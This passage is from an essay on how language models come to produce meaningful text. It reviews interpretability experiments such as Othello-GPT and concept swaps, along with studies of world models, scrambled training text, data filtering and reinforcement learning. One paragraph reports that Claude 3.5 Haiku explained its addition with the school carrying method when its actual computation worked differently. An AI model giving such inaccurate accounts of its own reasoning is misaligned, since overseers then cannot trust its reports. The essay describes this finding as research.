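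Researchers at Anthropic found a direction in the vectors of Claude 3 Sonnet, meaning a pattern that can be present more or less strongly. This pattern became active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for photographs of it. In a well-known intervention, the researchers fixed the pattern's strength at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form. Claude would normally have answered that it had none, but this time it said that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

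### A board that nobody described

The best-known early experiment used the board game Othello. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from millions of randomly generated games. The lists contained only the names of squares, such as "E3", with no rules and no indication that there was a board or that a move can flip the opponent's discs. After training, the model's top prediction was almost always a legal move.

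Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the contents of each square from the model's activity. The best probes were wrong about fewer than 2% of squares, compared with about a quarter for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. They also edited the activity so that the probe's output for a chosen square changed to a disc of the other colour. The model's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the edited board. This worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, so the model can't have been relying on similar games from its training.

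Othello-GPT shows that next-token prediction can produce something like the tourist's map. But inferring the world from text is unusually easy in Othello, because a list of moves completely determines the board. Ordinary writing leaves out most of the world, and some of what it includes is false.

### The missing spider

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The answer is Austin, and the sentence never mentions Texas. They found internal activity for Texas between the activity for Dallas and that for Austin. When they replaced the Texas activity with activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found that the model selected possible rhymes before it wrote the line that would end in one. They reported that the method gave a satisfying picture for only about a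 quarter of the prompts they tried.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) tested the same ideas more systematically, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a tiny change to a vector in the middle of the model would affect the probability of each token, both immediately and later in the text. Averaging these effects over a thousand passages gives one direction for each token. If a vector points strongly along the "spider" direction, the model is generally more disposed to write "spider" at some point, even if it never does in the current text.

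One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The answer is 8, and neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word "spider". The lens still showed "spider" in the middle layers. The researchers then swapped it for "ant". If a vector contained 3 units of the spider direction and none of the ant direction, the swap would give it 3 units of ant and none of spider, and leave the rest unchanged. After the swap, the model answered 6 instead of 8.

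They repeated this with 50 prompts that each needed an unstated step, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The answer that matched the replacement became the model's top prediction in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swapping "spider" for "ant" took effect earlier in the model than swapping "8" for "6", by about 17% of the model's depth. This is what you would expect if the model settles on the animal first and then uses it to find the number of legs. If the animal swap worked only because the "spider" direction contained a bit of "8" and the "ant" direction a bit of "6", both swaps should work in the same layers.

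Rhymes gave a similar result. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model continued "Prepared to face the coming fight." At the start of that line, the lens already showed "fight". When the researchers swapped it for "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight", so the planned rhyme was also affecting the word before it.

### Information that is present but not used

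Another experiment shows why being able to read a state in a model doesn't establish that the model uses it for the task at hand. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in languages that the text never named, and the lens showed the name of the language whatever the task was. For a Spanish passage, they then replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the model's internal state. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when the task was to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model relied on this state to answer questions about the text, but not to continue it.

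They then removed the ten strongest lens directions at each token, across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to write. In the most severe version, accuracy on the two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model could still judge whether a sentence was grammatical, classify a review as positive or negative and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. It also continued ordinary documents fluently, though some of its predictions now fitted a typical document of that kind rather than the particular one.

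A model can apparently write grammatical, plausible sentences without the states found with the lens, but it needs those states to combine facts that the text leaves unstated. So two of the properties that make text look meaningful could have different sources, with fluency coming from practised word patterns and reasoning from internal representations.

The lens also misses concepts that don't match a single token. In a further test, the researchers swapped one country, month, animal or number for another in several kinds of question, such as replacing "France" with "China" and asking for the capital, the language and the continent. The model gave the right answer for the replacement in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. The swap worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or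 the lens may have the wrong directions for them.

### Who has checked these results?

The researchers work at Anthropic and studied the company's own models, so replication matters. Anthropic invited outside experts to respond, and their replies appear in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In one reply, Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights. He finds the evidence for a working memory inside these models overwhelming but is less convinced by some of the finer claims about its structure.

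Nanda also considers a rival explanation. When a prompt asks for the capital of the country that makes champagne, the model might never identify France as a separate step. It might combine a general "Frenchness" with the instruction to name a capital, and arrive at Paris directly. France and Paris would then both derive from that Frenchness, and swapping either should work about equally well. In Anthropic's results, swapping the country worked better in the middle layers, which counts against this explanation. But on some of the Qwen prompts Nanda examined, the two swaps were about equally effective, so it may still be right for some questions.

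The "global workspace" in the title refers to a theory of the human brain, in which information becomes conscious when many specialised processes gain access to it. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, call the discovery a landmark but list important differences between models and the human brain, including models' lack of a body and of lasting memories. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences. The answer doesn't affect the question of representation, since the spider experiment would have had the same result in either case.

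### Maps with streets that don't exist

A model can also make good predictions from an inaccurate internal map. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a language model on taxi journeys in New York, and it learned to give usable routes. According to Communications of the ACM, they reconstructed the street plan implied by the model's internal state. It contained flyovers and direct street connections that don't exist in Manhattan. When the prompt included closures and diversions, the model produced impossible routes.

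The failure is informative because knowing how the streets connect helps most when the usual route is closed. A driver who has memorised thousands of journeys can do very well on an ordinary day without that knowledge. The taxi model seems to have had a partly correct map, which was good enough for the journeys it usually had to predict.

In 2025 Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on planetary orbits. They trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. Then they trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, and looked for the formula that best fit its predictions. Newton's law says that the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The formula they found looked nothing like Newton's law, and a different sample of solar systems gave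 a different formula.

This counts against Sutskever's argument, because the model predicted well without finding the law behind the data. A defender could reply that Kepler also predicted planetary positions without a law of force, and he still understood something about the planets. The model's task was to predict positions, so it may have learned regularities in the orbits without needing forces. But Kepler's laws were the same for every planet. The changing formulas suggest that the model relied on local rules that worked for the cases at hand, although the test directly shows only what the model could easily learn next.

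Vafa and colleagues also trained Othello models further to reconstruct the whole board. The models often produced a wrong board that had the same legal next moves as the right one. Training on prediction rewards a model for distinguishing situations when the difference affects what comes next. When two situations lead to the same next token, failing to distinguish them doesn't make the model's prediction worse at that step.

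### Defining a word and then misusing it

Marina Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) found a different kind of failure, which they called "potemkin understanding" after the fake villages that supposedly impressed Catherine the Great. They asked several models to define concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. About 94% of the definitions were correct, but the models were much less reliable at applying the concepts they had just defined. One model, for example, correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB poem, but filled a gap in such a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked about the word, the model answered that it didn't rhyme.

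We normally accept a good definition as evidence of understanding, because people who can define a rhyme scheme can nearly always recognise one. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams designed for people depend on this. If a model can define a concept perfectly and still make mistakes with it that no person would make, its exam results aren't good evidence that it understands.

Cappelen and Dever would probably object that poor performance doesn't show there is no mind. That is fair, but the potemkin results challenge a more specific claim, that the same internal state underlies both defining a concept and using it. If a single state for "ABAB" produced both the definition and the choice of rhyme, the two should succeed or fail together more often. The France and China experiment did find a shared state, since one edit changed the answers to several questions. The potemkin results suggest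 that for some concepts, a model learns to talk about the concept and to use it by at least partly separate routes. The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier, so the error rates are probably lower now.

### Adding without carrying

In 2024 Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found that several open models, including Llama 3, do arithmetic with what they called a "bag of heuristics" rather than an orderly procedure. Many individual units in the network each respond to a rough pattern in the numbers. For 226 − 68, one unit might make every answer between 150 and 180 more likely, while another does the same for answers that end in 8. Neither unit can do subtraction, but enough of them together single out 158.

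Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the calculation estimated the rough size of the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5. If the estimate narrows the sum to the numbers from 88 to 97, only 95 ends in 5. When they asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. That explanation matched what people write about addition, but not how the model had calculated the sum.

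These results count against the idea that a model which adds correctly must have learned the school method. They don't show that the model lacks representations, because a state that tracks the last digit of a sum represents something about that sum. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked on (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Gurnee and colleagues could read 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers. The model had the right intermediate results in the right order, even if it reached each one by combining rough patterns.

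Ben Levinstein, a philosopher at the University of Illinois, told Communications of the ACM that models contain partial hypotheses about components of the world, which work alongside shallower rules. This fits the evidence better than either extreme. It also means that how a model handles spiders is weak evidence of how it handles subtraction, so researchers have to test whether it represents each subject separately.

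### What would count as understanding?

On the ability view, a model understands spiders if it reliably answers questions about them, including new and awkward ones, so testing its understanding doesn't require experiments on its internal vectors. Those experiments can still help predict whether the ability will last. For example, a model with a faulty internal map of Manhattan may give good directions until a street closes, then fail to find a detour.

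The experiments bear most directly on the internal-model sense of understanding. Othello-GPT had internal states that mirrored the board, and changing them changed its moves. The spider and planned-rhyme examples meet the same standard on a smaller scale. The taxi model, whose map of Manhattan includes non-existent streets, meets it only in part. The standard doesn't specify how many such streets a map can contain and still count as a map of Manhattan. Queloz and Beckmann allow for degrees of understanding, which is deeper when the internal model is more compact, more accurate and useful over a wider range. They also suggest looking at mistakes, because someone who understands a subject makes errors that follow from the limits of their picture of it, while someone who doesn't makes erratic ones.

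Understanding in the explanatory sense requires more, and the orbit experiment is a fair test of it. Newton could explain why the planets follow Kepler's laws. The model could predict the orbits, but its answers about force didn't amount to a law. Queloz and Beckmann expect this from a system trained only for accurate prediction. People have to justify their claims and teach them to others, which favours short, general principles. Without that pressure, a network may learn something accurate but too complicated for anyone to state. Queloz and Beckmann call this "opaque understanding", though a critic who thinks understanding requires grasping why things happen might not call it understanding.

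The grounding sense is the hardest to satisfy. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a very clever octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands and listens to the English messages passing through it. It learns the patterns so well that it can take one islander's place in the conversation. They argue that it still doesn't know what a coconut is, because nothing has ever connected the word "coconut" with coconuts.

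The spider experiment doesn't answer the octopus argument. The state that the researchers swapped might stand for spiders, or for the word "spider" and its connections with other words. Replacing it with "ant" would change the answer from 8 to 6 in either case. Williams raises the general problem that a state may match the world only because it matches language, which itself partly matches the world. He thinks the match must also explain the system's success at a task that concerns the world.

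Some results make the purely verbal reading less plausible. Gurnee and colleagues asked a model in Chinese for the opposite of "small", and the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers. When they swapped these for "long" and "longer", the model's answer changed from the Chinese word for "big" to the one for "long". The Golden Gate Bridge direction responded to photographs as well as to text in several languages. States like these can't be tied to a single word. But these results won't satisfy someone who thinks grounding requires seeing a spider or being able to run away from one.

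### Something for training to build

The representation account is mostly compatible with the selection and human-text accounts. If a model has a state for spiders, it acquired that state in training, which was possible because people had written sensibly about spiders. The state then explains how the model gets from webs to the number 8. Jin's robot model shows how such abilities develop during training. Early on, it wrote random instructions. By the midpoint, it had learned the grammar of the programming language, but its programs still failed. About three-quarters of the way through, it was writing correct programs for over 90% of the prompts.

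Selection may even help explain how a state can be *about* something, according to a proposal by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière that Beckmann and Queloz discuss. On many theories, a real representation must be able to be wrong, and it can be wrong only if it has a function. An internal state can get its function from whatever made it persist, as the frog's habit of snapping at flies does, and training preserves states because they help the model succeed. If the Golden Gate Bridge direction persisted because it helped the model deal with text about the bridge, then its activity during a question about the model's own body is a mistake and not just an unusual event.

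The accounts do conflict when their defenders also deny that models track what they write about. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro concluded from the comparison with evolution that models have no states about the world, and Floridi and colleagues concluded that models only go from quoted words to other quoted words. Neither conclusion follows from the claim that training or human writing is responsible for the output, and the intervention experiments give reason to doubt both. The reader account is harder to reconcile with these experiments if it says that readers supply all the meaning, because the swap from "spider" to "ant" changed the answer before anybody had read it.

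Gurnee and colleagues also compared a model before and after post-training. The base model already had the states that the lens finds, and post-training mainly changed what they contained and when. In one test, a user mentions taking a dangerous dose of medication, apparently unaware of the danger. In the base model, "WARNING" and "dangerous" appeared only after the model had begun to write a reply. After post-training, they appeared while the model was still processing the user's message.

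## Which does the work, the training or the text?

A language model needs both training and text in both the selection and human-text accounts. The accounts differ over whether training or text makes the output look meaningful, but there may be no answer to how much each contributes, because they work together.

The geneticist Richard Lewontin explained why in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted 2006). If two men lay bricks to build a wall, you can compare their contributions by counting each man's bricks. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be absurd. Lewontin thought it even more absurd to say that so many inches of a man's height came from his genes and so many from his environment.

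The two-capitals example works the same way. The table below adds a third learner that uses only word frequencies, and a second text with the same words in random order. Each number is the lowest loss a learner can reach, in bits per six words.

| Learner | Sentences as written | Words in random order |
|---|---|---|
| Knows only how common each word is | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| Uses the previous word | 2 | 17.5 |
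| Uses the whole sentence so far | 1 | 17.5 |

If we start with the simplest learner and scrambled text, we get from 17.5 bits to 1 only by both replacing the learner and putting the words in order. Either change alone improves nothing, so whichever we make second seems to account for the whole fall.

Biologists often ask instead how much of the variation in a population comes from each cause. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, accepts that it makes no sense to credit genes or environment in a single case, but says that one of them may still cause more of the variation across a population. Lewontin warned that the answer depends on which population you study. If every developer used the learner in the bottom row, all the differences between their models would come from the text, whereas the learner would account for all the differences if they all used the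 sentences as written.

Lewontin recommended studying the whole pattern of outcomes for different combinations of causes, which geneticists call the norm of reaction. The table above is a small example. Nobody can fill in such a table for every possible learner and text, but researchers have filled in parts of it by changing either the learner or the text while keeping the other fixed or nearly fixed.

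### Two trillion tokens in a table

Developers had trillions of tokens of text years before they had a program that could write a passable essay. In 2007 Thorsten Brants and colleagues at Google counted the five-word sequences in a corpus of 2 trillion tokens, to help with machine translation. A program can use such a table to predict text by looking up the last four words and seeing which word usually followed them. In 2020 OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, less than a sixth as many, and GPT-3 could write a passable essay, which a program using the table could not.

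One reason is that most sequences never occur, even in an enormous corpus. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 3 × 10²³ possible five-word sequences, and 2 trillion tokens can include at most one in 150 billion of them. Most of the missing sequences are gibberish, but many are sensible. The table also treats "dog" and "brindock" as unrelated entries, so nothing it records about a vet examining a dog helps it predict a sentence about a vet examining a brindock. A neural network can give the two words similar vectors, so that what it learns about one also affects its predictions about the other.

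In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) tested how much better a table could do with no limit on length. Their program finds the longest ending of the text so far that appears anywhere in the corpus, then counts what came next in those places. If the last 15 tokens appear somewhere but the last 16 don't, the program uses the 15. They built an index of 5 trillion tokens, but ran this test on a corpus of 360 billion, after removing documents that overlapped too much with the test texts.

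A table of five-token sequences correctly predicted 29% of the tokens in human writing, and a version with no limit on sequence length predicted 47%. When this version could match at least 15 tokens of preceding text, it was right more than 75% of the time. It was good at finishing long words, common phrases and names such as "Trinity College", but not at recalling facts.

The 47% fits the human-text account, since it shows how much of people's writing repeats earlier writing in a form that a program can exploit by lookup alone. Liu and colleagues also found that the table could improve a neural network's predictions. They measured the improvement by perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Combining the table's predictions with those of the largest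 Llama 2 model lowered the perplexity from 4.59 to 4.21.

But in preliminary tests, adding the table did not help the networks write, and could make their writing worse. The table occasionally predicted a completely irrelevant token, and the rest of the text then went off topic. A program can therefore predict nearly half of human writing by copying and still be unable to write a sensible page. That favours the selection account's emphasis on what training builds, although the comparison doesn't show whether the network's advantage comes from its design or from how developers train it.

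Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, measured how often simple rules based on short sequences pick the same next token as a transformer. The rules matched the transformer on 79% of predictions for a corpus of simple children's stories and 68% for Wikipedia. The differences add up over a passage. If each token had an independent 68% chance of agreement, the two would agree on all of the next 20 tokens in only about one in 2,200 passages.

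Futrell and Mahowald (2026) argue in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* that what a system learns from doesn't determine what it can represent. People learn to speak from sounds, but what they know about language isn't limited to sounds. Their argument is a reply to some linguists who still say that language models can't learn the structure of language because, like phrase tables, they learn from strings of words.

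### Changing the network or the goal

Replacing one modern neural network with another seems to matter much less than replacing a phrase table with a neural network, since those two are very different. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) plotted loss on ordinary text against loss on the correct answers to test questions for more than 6,000 model versions saved at different points in training. Versions from the same training run fell on a smooth curve.

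Changing the corpus moved the curve a long way. Changing the size of the network hardly moved it, and neither did replacing Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which has a substantially different design. Two models that learn from the same corpus and reach the same loss will probably do about equally well on the tests, whatever their design.

The human-text account would lead us to expect this result, but the result also illustrates Lewontin's warning. All the learners in the study were modern neural networks trained to predict tokens. When all the learners are capable, differences in the text will account for most of the remaining variation. The curves also relate one loss to another, so they don't show how much training a network needs to reach a given loss, or whether another kind of learner could reach it.

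A study of memory shows how hard it is to separate the effects of text from those of design when researchers can vary only one of them. People who memorise a list usually remember the first and last items best. Janik (2023), in *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models*, gave GPT-J, an open transformer, lists of 20 facts such as "Paul has a guitar", followed by unrelated text and an unfinished sentence about one of the people. The model also did best on facts at the beginning and end of the list, even though a transformer has the whole text available at once and nothing fades with time.

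Janik suggests that people organise their writing to suit their own memories, and that the model picked up the pattern from the text. As evidence, he points out that a very small model that encodes word position the same way didn't favour the last facts, so the design alone doesn't produce that effect. But small and large networks also learn differently. As Janik says, the ideal test would be an equally capable model with a very different design, but none existed when he wrote. Networks like Mamba make that test more practical.

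The goal of training can matter even when the sentences stay the same. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. For example, "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait?" In every training example, a network could form the right question either by moving the first auxiliary verb or by moving the main verb's auxiliary.

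The two rules produce different questions from the test sentences. For "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", the first rule produces "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?" The second produces the correct question, "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?"

Ahuja and colleagues compared five training goals on this task and four similar ones, omitting combinations that made no sense. Only ordinary next-token prediction consistently led the networks to the structural rule. One of the other goals used the same kind of network but counted only errors in the question, while next-token prediction also counted errors in the statement before it.

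This result fits the selection account, because changing the criterion changed what the networks learned from the same sentences. A defender of the human-text account could answer that counting more errors just let the networks learn from more of the text. Ahuja and colleagues also found that the outcome depended on the data. The networks tended to learn the structural rule when a grammar based on it gave the better combination of simplicity and fit to the sentences, but they did not learn it in a case where a grammar based on word order did better. The networks were small and learned from artificial sentences, so we can't infer from this experiment how much the training goal matters for a chatbot.

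### Scrambled English

Training the same model on scrambled text gives more direct evidence of what the text contributes. Linguists became interested in such experiments because Noam Chomsky and others claimed that language models learn "impossible" languages, which no human community could speak, as easily as real ones.

*Mission* (Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2024) tested the claim by training a small version of GPT-2 from scratch on English and on several altered forms of it. One version reversed each sentence, and another shuffled the words according to a fixed rule for each sentence length. A third moved the marker for singular or plural four words past the verb, so placing it correctly required counting. The most extreme version put the words of every sentence in a new random order. GPT-2 learned ordinary English most efficiently and had the most trouble with the randomly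 ordered version.

Only some of these alterations destroy information. A fixed, reversible rule destroys none, so an ideal learner would predict the altered text as well as it predicts English. In the two-capitals corpus, the first word of "France of capital the is Paris" carries 1 bit and the rest carry none, the same total as in the original sentence. Random shuffling does destroy information. Six different words can come in 720 orders, so shuffling them adds log₂ 720, or about 9.5 bits, that no learner can eliminate.

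So if a network struggles with a reversible scramble, the difficulty comes from the network. In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that larger models struggled less. The table shows how much higher each model's perplexity was on altered English than on ordinary English.

| Alteration | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2, 1B | Llama 3.2, 3B | Qwen2.5, 0.5B | Qwen2.5, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
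| Verb marker four words late | 33% | 15% | 13% | 2% | 1% |
| Fixed shuffle for each length | 58% | 39% | 37% | 22% | 17% |
| Random order | 84% | 88% | 92% | 34% | 39% |

The numbers after the names are billions of weights, also called parameters. Percentages for different families aren't strictly comparable, but within each family the larger model does better with the two reversible changes, relative to ordinary English, and worse with random order.

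Jia and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on meaning and less on grammar. The results don't require that explanation, because any learner that came closer to the ideal would show much the same pattern. Llama and Qwen had also learned ordinary English before the researchers trained them further on the scrambled versions. So the experiment tests how well a large model adapts what it knows, not whether it could have learned from scrambled text alone.

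Researchers disagree about how easily small networks learn languages altered in reversible ways. Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, applied Kallini and colleagues' method to nine languages, using 90 million tokens of Wikipedia for each. GPT-2 usually learned the altered language as easily as the original, and sometimes more easily. None of their alterations used truly random order. *Anything Goes?* (2025), however, reproduced the original ranking of the shuffled versions of English with a tenth of the text.

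The answer may depend on the language and the type of network. In *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?* (2025), real English was easier for models to learn over the course of training than versions with unlikely word orders, but real Japanese had no such advantage. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports that GPT-2 learned English more efficiently than some altered versions, while an older type of network, the LSTM, showed hardly any difference. The paper describes its evidence as limited.

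The human-text account predicted the damage from random order, since shuffling removes the structure that writers' choices gave the text. The improvement with size fits the selection account, since a more capable learner can find order that a weaker one misses. But perplexity measures only how well a model predicts text, and a model that predicted reversed English perfectly would write sentences that make sense only when read backwards.

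### Simpler text and missing subjects

Researchers can also simplify the training text. In 2023 Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li at Microsoft created a corpus called TinyStories by having GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories with words that a typical three- or four-year-old would know. Models with fewer than 10 million parameters, trained on these stories, could write several paragraphs of fluent, consistent story. Models more than ten times that size, trained on ordinary text, could seldom stay coherent for long.

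The result supports the human-text account, because a change of corpus gave tiny networks a skill that larger ones lacked. Size still matters, though. A small network has limited capacity, which it can devote to grammar and plot because the stories use so few words and situations. The same network couldn't explain a tax form. The stories also came from larger models, so the small models learned from human writing only indirectly.

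Other experiments remove a subject from the corpus and measure what the model loses. On the human-text account, a model shouldn't know about things that its corpus never mentions. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological weapons and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. The models did much worse on questions about the subject, while their other abilities were about the same. They could still use the missing information when it appeared in the prompt, an ability they had presumably developed from text on other subjects.

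It is hard to remove a subject cleanly from training text, because a history of a town may include two sentences about its hospital. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tries to prevent models from learning medicine while preserving their knowledge of biology. It concludes that models can learn a capability from short stretches inside longer documents. A filter that removes whole documents has to discard a lot of harmless text to catch those stretches, so the paper's method filters individual tokens instead.

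A model can also lose its ability to handle a subject even when text about it stays in the corpus. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested a method called SGTM on models trained on Wikipedia. During training, text on the unwanted subject can change only a reserved set of weights, which the developers can later disable. In tests with biology and with military subjects, this made the models worse at predicting text on the unwanted subject than even strict filtering did, at the same loss on the text they were meant to handle well. Training was less efficient, however. The selection account explains this result better, since changing how training used the text had a greater effect than removing some of it.

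*Natural Ungrokking* (2026) found the reverse case, in which filtering can remove a rule without deleting any example of it. Under the pronoun rule it studied, a model should expect "she" after a girl's name, for instance, even if "he" is more common in the corpus overall. When the researchers changed how often different pronouns appeared, a small model with 11.5 million parameters no longer kept the rule through training, and the overall loss didn't reveal this. The examples were still in the text, but the statistics around them had changed, which changed what was useful for the model to keep. Nobody yet knows whether large models lose rules in the same way.

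### What post-training adds

Post-training offers another comparison, because developers can train copies of one pretrained model differently. In an early example, published in 2022, OpenAI used demonstrations and human ratings to turn versions of GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

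The selection account predicts this, since a model rewarded in training for helpful answers should give more of them than one trained only to continue documents. But raters' preferences don't measure knowledge. The larger GPT-3 may have been able to give a good answer but continued the question with more questions instead. The training also relied on people, who supplied the demonstrations and ratings.

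Reinforcement learning on checkable answers, which reinforces the attempts that succeed, gives a better test because the reward doesn't depend on anyone's taste. If it produces abilities that the pretrained model lacked, the case for the selection account is strong. If it only makes existing abilities more reliable, most of the explanation lies in pretraining and the text behind it.

In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues tried to tell these apart by letting models attempt each problem many times. If a model has probability *p* of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

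1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a more than 99% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Suppose a pretrained model has this 5% chance on each of ten problems, and reinforcement learning raises the chance to 90% on eight of them but lowers it to zero on the other two. The expected number of problems solved rises from 0.5 to 7.2 with one attempt at each, but falls from about 9.9 to 8 with 100 attempts.

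Yue and colleagues found that, in several families of models, those trained with reinforcement learning did better than their pretrained versions when each had a single attempt, but the pretrained versions caught up and often did better when both had many. They concluded that current methods mostly made models more likely to find solutions they could already produce.

Lucky guesses complicate this test. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, random guessing has about a 23% chance of producing it at least once in 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues checked some of the models' working and found valid solutions, so guessing can't explain all the results.

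The same year, Rulin Shao and colleagues reported that a Qwen model's score on a set of mathematics problems rose by about 21 percentage points when they rewarded its answers at random. Rewarding correct answers raised the score by about 29. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the model can't have learned any from them. Shao and colleagues suggested that the training method slightly favours whatever the model already tends to write. This Qwen model often worked through problems by writing computer code, which was useful, and training made it use code more often. Llama models, which didn't have this tendency, gained little or nothing.

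Other researchers then found signs that Qwen had seen many of the test problems during pretraining. Only correct rewards produced steady gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. So the random-reward result is a warning about one family of models and one popular test, and doesn't show that the content of rewards never matters.

In the main reply to Yue and colleagues, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia tried longer reinforcement learning, training a model with 1.5 billion parameters for over 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it was given. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest. However, the starting model had already learned from the worked solutions of a much stronger reasoning model, so the experiment doesn't compare reinforcement learning with pretraining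 alone.

The two sides partly differ over what counts as a new ability. A language model gives every possible token some probability, so in principle even an untrained one would eventually write a correct proof. If training raises the chance of a solution from one in a billion to one in two, it is reasonable to say the model has gained an ability, even though a solution was always possible. In the experiments of Yue and colleagues, by contrast, a few hundred attempts were often enough to produce a solution.

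So the 2025 dispute still has no general answer in 2026. How much reinforcement learning adds seems to depend on how long it lasts, the tasks, and what the model could do beforehand. These studies used models that are small by current standards, and the companies with the largest training runs rarely release the pretrained versions that outsiders would need to repeat the comparison.

### Learning from other models' text

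All these comparisons assume the text existed before training. That is less true than it used to be, because models now generate some of the text that later models are trained on.

In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of language models, each on text written by the one before. Their best-known example starts with a passage about medieval church towers, but by the ninth generation the model was writing about jackrabbits with tails of various colours. The training procedure was the same each time, but the text got worse. The human-text account would predict this, since each generation's training text is further from what people wrote.

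Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, analyses one cause with a much simpler kind of model, which predicts from short sequences of tokens. If a word makes up a fraction *p* of the text, the chance that it doesn't appear in a new batch of *M* tokens is

(1 − *p*)ᴹ.

In one demonstration, Riis trained such a model on Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction and produced 120,000 tokens per generation. A word that occurs once in 100,000 tokens would have about a 30% chance of not appearing in a batch that size. If each batch completely replaces the last, a word missing from one batch cannot appear in later ones.

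Riis calls this drift, after the way rare genes can disappear from a small population by chance. The process doesn't favour common words, and a rare word's expected frequency stays the same from one generation to the next. Phrases can disappear in the same way, and the model then uses shorter, more generic ones. Riis cites earlier work which found that the decline can stop if developers keep adding real data.

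But people filter what models write. They choose among drafts and test code, and websites rank some pages above others. Riis shows that the outcome depends on what this filtering selects for. If it only reflects patterns already common in the text, the text eventually becomes simple enough for a model with a short memory to reproduce. If it selects for a quality such as correctness, and that quality requires more than a short memory, the deeper structure can survive.

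Another of Riis's theorems concerns a later model that learns from the published text. Let *q* stand for the probabilities of the next token in that text, and *p* for the probabilities the model gives. The model's average loss is

*H*(*q*) + *D*(*q*‖*p*).

The first term is the uncertainty of the text itself, which training can't change. The second is a penalty for the difference between *p* and *q*, and it is zero only when the two match. Lowering the loss therefore moves the model towards *q*. The loss is lowest when the model matches *q*, or comes as close as its design allows. Since the filter helped to determine *q*, the model's output reflects the filter's selections even though the model never receives a reward from it.

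In the two-capitals example, the weaker model, whose only input was the previous word, wrote false sentences half the time. Suppose an editor deletes every false sentence from its output and publishes the rest. The published text is just like the original corpus, so a new model trained on it that uses the whole sentence so far will learn to write only true sentences. If the editor misses half of the false sentences, a third of the published sentences will be false, and so will a third of what the new model writes.

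Even a perfect editor wouldn't help a new model that could use only the previous word, because the model's design can't represent the connection the editor preserved.

The theorem assumes unlimited text and training that finds the best possible fit. Riis doesn't claim that transformers behave exactly like his simpler models. Filtering can also remove useful text. A corpus of finished proofs can teach a model what a proof looks like, but it leaves out the failed attempts that would help the model learn to search for one.

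The editor makes it hard to say which account explains the new model's true sentences. A defender of the human-text account can say that those sentences were in the new model's corpus. But they came from an earlier model that wrote falsehoods as often as truths, and only the truths were left because the editor rejected the rest, which sounds like selection.

Developers can make the same choice in practice. Suppose a model writes a thousand programs and 200 of them pass a test. The developer can reward those attempts by adjusting the model's weights directly, or add the 200 programs to the next model's corpus. The test favours the same programs either way, but it influences the first model through training and the next model through text.

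People also filter one another's writing. Publishers reject manuscripts, and the editors of an online encyclopedia correct one another's mistakes. Even a corpus of text written before the first chatbot therefore reflected many people's judgements about what was worth keeping, as well as what its authors wanted to say.

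## Copying, recombination or something new

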